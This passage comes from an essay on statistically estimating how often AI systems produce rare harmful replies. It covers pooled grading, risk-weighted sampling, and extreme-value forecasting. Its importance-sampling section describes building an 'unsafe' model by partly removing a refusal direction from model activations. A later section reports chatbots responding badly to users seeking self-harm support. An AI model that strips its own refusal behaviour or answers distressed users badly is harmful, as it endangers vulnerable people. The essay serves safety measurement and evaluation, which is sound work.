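At a prevalence *p* of 0.1%, testing 10,000 conversations in pools of 32 takes about 630 tests. The best pool size is close to 1/√*p*, far smaller than the 1.59/*p* that is best for estimating prevalence alone.

| Prevalence | Best pool size | Tests per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 317 | 0.006 |
| 0.1% | 32 | 0.063 |
| 1% | 11 | 0.20 |
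| 10% | 4 | 0.59 |

Above a prevalence of about 31%, no pool size saves any tests.

The saving is much smaller in tokens, because the grader reads every conversation once in its pool and about 3% of them again. Suppose the instructions are 2,000 tokens long and each conversation is 1,000. If all tokens are billed at full price, pools of 32 with retesting cost 61% less than grading each conversation separately. If the provider caches the instructions and charges a tenth of the price for them, the saving falls to 13%. With cached instructions and 5,000-token conversations, it is less than 1%.

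False alarms add retests. If each harmless conversation has a 0.5% chance of triggering the grader, the grader will flag about 17% of pools of 32 instead of 3%, and the average number of tests per conversation will rise to about 0.20.

Retesting shows which conversation in a flagged pool was harmful and how severe it was, but it can't find an incident in a pool that the grader cleared. If the grader flags 50% of the pools that contain one severe incident and recognizes 90% of severe incidents when it reads them alone, it will find about 45% of the severe incidents.

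An analyst could ask only whether each pool contains a severe incident. At a rate of one in 100,000, the formula gives a pool size of 317, but the grader would have to notice one conversation among 317, and would probably find more severe incidents with smaller pools.

Pooling saves less testing when an analyst looks for several harms at once. EPA called retesting for several attributes an open problem in 1995. If an analyst tracks 20 harms, each with a prevalence of 0.1%, about 2% of conversations contain at least one of them. Nearly half of all pools of 32 would then need retesting, and the number of tests would rise to about 0.51 per conversation. Pools of eight would reduce it to 0.27.

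Retesting is possible only if the original units still exist. EPA says laboratories must store part of each sample until all testing is complete, and Vitkus recommends keeping every increment in its own container. With conversation logs, the analyst must record which conversations went into each pool and keep their text until the retests are finished. If a company deleted the text after the pooled test, it could still report a prevalence but could not find out what was in a flagged pool.

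### The pipeline study

EPA's example of retesting comes from a gas pipeline contaminated with PCBs. Under a settlement with Pennsylvania, the Texas Eastern Pipeline Company had to survey and clean up 19 sites. The PCBs had come from dumping, trash pits, air emissions and weed killer sprayed along fences, so nobody knew where the hot spots were. The survey took about 12,000 soil samples and cost around $33 million.

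Statisticians later used the survey data to work out how much testing compositing could have saved. For one set of 360 samples, measuring 90 composites of four would have given unbiased estimates of the mean and variance with only a small loss of precision. Eight more measurements, one for each sample in two of the composites, would have identified the most contaminated sample, and another 12 would have identified the four most contaminated.

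A few retests can be enough to find the most contaminated sample because a composite's reading limits how contaminated any sample in it can be. Suppose each composite combines four samples in equal amounts, and the highest composite reads 200 parts per million (ppm). Its four samples must add up to 800, and retesting shows that the highest of them is 600. A composite that reads 160 could contain a sample as high as 640, so it needs retesting too. One that reads 140 could contain at most 560, so it doesn't.

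This method works less well on a short severity scale. Suppose a grader scores conversations from 0 to 3, where 3 is severe, and 5% of conversations are mild cases that score 1. About a fifth of pools of 32 would have a total score of 3 or more from mild cases alone, and the analyst would have to retest all of those pools to rule out a severe case.

A site counted as clean if 90% of its samples were below 10 ppm and none exceeded 25 ppm. Pooling cut the cost of classifying samples as above or below 10 ppm by 50% at one of the cleaner sites, but by only 9% at the dirtiest. With composites of four, the retest threshold falls to 2.5 ppm, which many composites at a dirty site would exceed. These savings are best-case because the statisticians only simulated the composites by averaging.

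The two-part cleanup rule would also suit AI logs. A company could set a limit on the prevalence of ordinary harmful outputs and treat any severe incident as a failure. As with the soil, the second part would apply only to the conversations the company sampled.

The statisticians combined samples from neighboring spots. This made the estimate of the mean less precise, but it kept contaminated samples together, which reduced retesting. An analyst could likewise pool each user's conversations. Ten harmful conversations scattered at random among 10,000 will fall into about ten pools of 32 and require about 320 retests, compared with 32 if they all fall into one pool. Grouping biases the simple formula for yes-or-no pools, but an analyst who retests every flagged pool can count the harmful conversations directly instead.

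### Screening everything and sampling the results

Social-media companies have long estimated prevalence from unpooled samples. Facebook (2019) described labeling a sample of the content people had seen on its site, and compared the result to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. A simple random sample contains few rare cases, so an analyst can run a lightweight screening model on every item, then sample the suspicious ones more heavily. To keep the estimate unbiased, the analyst weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection.

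Suppose a log contains 10 million conversations, 100 of which are severe incidents. The screen flags 10,000 conversations, including 90 of the severe ones. An analyst then grades 5,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged conversations without error.

The analyst graded half of the flagged conversations, so each graded one counts as two in the estimate. The sample should contain about 45 severe incidents, which gives an estimate of 90 with a standard error of 9. A simple random sample of 10,000 conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing any of the 100 incidents.

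The unflagged group contains the other ten incidents among 9,990,000 conversations. The 5,000 graded conversations will almost certainly include none of them, so by the rule of three, the analyst can conclude only that the unflagged group probably contains fewer than about 6,000. The analyst therefore estimates that the log contains roughly 90 severe incidents that the screen flags, plus anywhere from zero to about 6,000 that it misses.

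About one sample in 200 would include an unflagged severe incident. That conversation would represent 1,998 others and raise the estimated total to nearly 2,100. The estimate is unbiased because these rare overestimates balance the many samples that give about 90, but its standard error is 142, which is more than the true total of 100. The best split of the 10,000 gradings puts nine-tenths of them in the unflagged group and still leaves a standard error of 109. Lowering the upper bound for the unflagged group from 6,000 to 100 would require grading about 300,000 unflagged conversations.

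The analyst could instead measure how often the screen catches known severe incidents. If it flagged 45 of 50, its sensitivity would probably be between 79% and 96%, and the 90 incidents in the flagged group would imply a total of 94 to 115. This range is far narrower, but it assumes that unknown incidents are as easy to recognize as known ones, and the incidents a company already knows about may be more obvious. Sharma and colleagues reported one sensitivity for moderate and severe cases together, so their screen could have been better or worse at catching severe cases alone.

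Screening can cost more than grading. If screening a conversation costs a hundredth as much as grading it, screening 10 million conversations costs as much as grading 100,000, ten times the number graded in the example. A company that already runs safety classifiers on all its traffic avoids most of this expense.

### Pinterest's daily estimates

Pinterest uses a version of this design every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Its existing safety models give each item a risk score, and the chance of selecting an item is proportional to

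views × (risk score + ε)

The small constant ε gives every item some chance of selection, even if its score is very low. An AI model then labels the sampled items. Conversations in a log usually have one reader each, so the formula would not need view counts. The estimated prevalence would be the sum of 1/(chance of selection) over the harmful conversations in the sample, divided by the same sum over all sampled conversations.

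In three policy areas, using risk scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, compared with sampling by views alone. Dobi and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 0.5% of items were violating. Adding the score to the sampling formula narrowed the 95% interval by 46%. Using the square of the score narrowed it by about another 15%, but using the fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself. When sampling depends so heavily on the score, a violating item with a low score is very unlikely to enter the sample, but it distorts the estimate badly if it does.

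A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When the researchers made the score worse at distinguishing violations, the bias stayed below 0.3%, while the interval widened by up to 63%.

When a sudden change triggers an alert, Pinterest also sends the violating items that most influence the estimate to human experts. Analysts studying severe incidents should do the same with any incident found in the unflagged group, because in the earlier example one grading mistake there would add 1,998 incidents to the estimated total.

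### Making rare replies more common

A log contains only the replies that a model happened to give, and the model might answer differently if asked the same question again. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a model will reply harmfully to a particular query. They showed that a few replies can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B replied harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when it always chose the most likely next word, but 74% of the queries produced at least one harmful reply when the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each.

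Sampling 10,000 replies to every query takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used importance sampling. This method draws samples from a distribution in which the rare event is common, then corrects for the difference from the original distribution.

1. The researchers compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless queries to find a direction associated with refusing.
2. They create an unsafe version of the model by partly removing that direction. To keep it close to the original, they can mix the two models' word probabilities or let the original model finish replies that the unsafe one has begun.
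3. They use a tenth of the queries to choose the settings that should give the most precise estimates.
4. The unsafe model writes *n* replies to each query, and a judge model marks each reply as harmful (*h* = 1) or not (*h* = 0).

If the original model would write a reply *x* with probability *P*(*x*) and the unsafe model with probability *Q*(*x*), the estimate is

risk of a harmful reply = (1/*n*) × Σ *h*(*x*) × *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)

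Suppose the original model replies harmfully to a query once in 10,000 times and the unsafe model does so once in five. Among 500 replies from the unsafe model, about 100 will be harmful. Their average weight is 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one.

The researchers report that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for similar estimates. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) later reported a less favorable result, using a small story-writing model that produced toxic text about 12 times per million attempts. With 14,336 samples, estimates from Angell's importance sampling method had a standard deviation of 37 per million, compared with an expected 29 per million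 or so for ordinary sampling, so the method saved nothing in this test. The comparison comes from researchers promoting a rival method, and the story model is far smaller than the models in the original paper. Still, the saving depends on how well the unsafe model imitates the original model's harmful replies.

The rival method, weighted ensemble sampling, uses only the original model. It starts many replies at once and pauses them at intervals to group similar ones. It then copies replies from small groups and drops some from large ones, adjusting the weights to keep each group's total weight the same. For example, if ten of 1,000 unfinished replies look dangerous, the method might turn them into 500 copies that together still count for 1%. The estimate is unbiased however the groups are chosen. On the story model, the best version was about as precise as ordinary sampling with twice as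 many replies.

The two methods differ more when the definition of harm changes. Liu, Didier and colleagues reused samples drawn for a narrow definition of toxic text to estimate the rate under a broader one. Angell's method gave an estimate 58% too low, because its unsafe model had learned to produce only text that fit the narrow definition. The best weighted ensemble estimate was off by about 1%. Companies often revise their definitions of harm, so this difference matters whenever an analyst plans to reuse a sample.

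### From one query to a whole deployment

A small change in a query's wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword 309 of the harmful queries in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. Llama-3.1-8B had about a one-in-8-million chance of replying harmfully to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 28% chance for one rewording of it.

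The researchers then estimated the chance that a set of new queries would include at least one very risky one. If *F* is the share of queries with a risk at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds it is

chance of at least one = 1 − *F*^*n*

If 99.9% of queries have a risk of 10% or less, a set of 1,000 new queries has a 63% chance of including at least one with a higher risk. The researchers estimated *F* from 30% of the reworded queries, and their estimate predicted the results for the other 70% well. However, a sample of about 2,300 queries provides almost no information about a type of query that occurs once in 100,000.

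Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, can be used to extrapolate further. Angell and colleagues drew on its framework but not its extrapolation formulas. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used those formulas in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimated the risk of each query in a small test set, transformed the ten highest values, fitted a line to them, and extended the line to larger sets. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the negative logarithm of the highest risk by a constant factor.

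Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a risk of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a risk of one in 10,000. The negative base-10 logarithm of the risk has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 would have a risk of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. Without this extrapolation, a developer who had tested only 1,000 queries would have no warning of these higher risks.

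Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries about dangerous chemicals and biological substances to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability that a model would produce particular dangerous text instead of having a judge assess complete replies. They also assumed that users would send the same kinds of queries as those in the test set.

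These risks are per query, so they don't measure the prevalence of harmful replies in deployment. To calculate that, an analyst would multiply each query's risk by its share of traffic and add up the results. A query with a 28% risk contributes nothing if no user sends it. A query with a risk of one in 10,000 that makes up 1% of traffic contributes one harmful reply per million, the same as a query with a 10% risk that makes up one in 100,000 queries. Angell and colleagues used fixed lists of test queries and left estimates for realistic user traffic to future work.

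A company could combine the two approaches by drawing queries at random from its log, estimating the risk of each, and averaging the estimates. This would reduce the error from seeing only one reply per query. But if nearly all the risk came from one query in a million, a sample of 10,000 queries would have only a 1% chance of including one.

Angell's method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. The researchers tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering. Applying it to long conversations would also require simulating the user, because a user's later messages depend on earlier replies.

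### Dividing incident reports by exposure

People without access to a log or a model can still count publicly reported incidents. The number of reports depends on how often people use AI systems, how often that use leads to harm, and how often someone reports the harm. If reports double, any of the three could have changed.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* separates use from harm in three steps. The analyst first writes a precise question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which event counts as harm, and over what period. The analyst then uses public data or expert judgment to estimate the number of harmful events and the amount of exposure in two periods, and finally compares the trends. For example, the trend is "mitigating" if exposure grows while harm per exposure falls, and "escalating" if both grow.

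In the case study on suicide and self-harm, exposure is the number of conversations in which US users seek support, and harm is the number in which the AI system responds badly. The researchers combined ChatGPT's user numbers, the US share of its users, its share of the chatbot market, and OpenAI's published figures on distressed users and poor responses.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
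| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |
| Matching reports in the OECD's incident database | 8 | 77 |
| Reports per million conversations seeking support | 2.0 | 6.4 |

The estimated share of harmful conversations fell by almost half, while reports per conversation more than tripled. Dividing reports by exposure would therefore have made AI systems look increasingly dangerous. Press coverage probably explains much of the difference, because the database draws on news stories and often includes several about the same case. After removing duplicates and general articles, the researchers found only one person harmed in 2024 and four in 2025.

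The 60% and 33% estimates are probably too high. They rely on OpenAI's tests of its models in "challenging" conversations about self-harm, and the models may have handled ordinary ones better. The researchers also applied OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot. If such errors were similar in both years, the downward trend could still be right. The researchers allowed for an error of up to a factor of 2 in each harm estimate and 1.5 in each exposure estimate. They then gave "mitigating" a weight of 59% and "escalating" 10%, with the remaining 32% unclassifiable. Even under the "mitigating" classification, the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds.

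Public reports are still useful for severe incidents because they can include what happened to a person after a conversation, which a log usually can't. The four people in the 2025 reports are a minimum. If the estimate of 4 million harmful conversations is right, about one in a million led to an identifiable case in the database, although most of those conversations may not have caused any serious injury.

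### What a published figure should state

Readers can't tell from a prevalence alone whether a design could have found severe incidents. Suppose a company draws 100,000 conversations at random from a year's log of 10 million, grades them in pools of 20 and retests every flagged pool. People then confirm 80 harmful outputs, none of them severe. The company could report the following.

| Information | Example |
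|---|---|
| Prevalence, with its definition and total | 0.10% of conversations (95% interval 0.08% to 0.12%) |
| Severe incidents, counted separately | 0 in 100,000 conversations |
| Pool size and arrangement | 5,000 pools of 20 in random order, with all flagged pools retested |
| Grader accuracy in this design | Found 80% of known harmful outputs and 60% of known severe ones hidden in pools |
| Smallest detectable severe rate | 1 in 20,000 conversations |

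The 80 confirmed cases give a prevalence of 0.10% after the company divides by the 80% sensitivity. The company has to measure this sensitivity on pools of the same size with the same retesting procedure. It doesn't need to adjust for false alarms if the people who confirmed the cases made no mistakes.

The last row gives the severe-incident rate at which the design would have a 95% chance of finding at least one severe incident. This rate is 3/(100,000 × 0.6), or 1 in 20,000, by the rule of three adjusted for the 60% sensitivity to severe incidents. If the table reported only "0 severe incidents", readers might not realize that the log of 10 million conversations could contain nearly 500.

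If the company finds severe incidents, it should report the count as well as a rate. Two incidents in the sample would be consistent with an expected number from about 0.2 to 7, and a rate of "0.002%" alone would hide that uncertainty. Vitkus similarly expects reports on radioactive sites to assess composites both individually and together, so that an acceptable average can't hide one high reading.

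A company that publishes the figure every year should also state the smallest change it could detect. Dobi and colleagues calculate that Pinterest's weekly averages can detect changes of 5% to 6.5% with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day. Two annual surveys like the one in the table would have an 80% chance of detecting a change in prevalence of about 44%, so a 20% fall, from 0.10% to 0.08%, could easily be due to chance.
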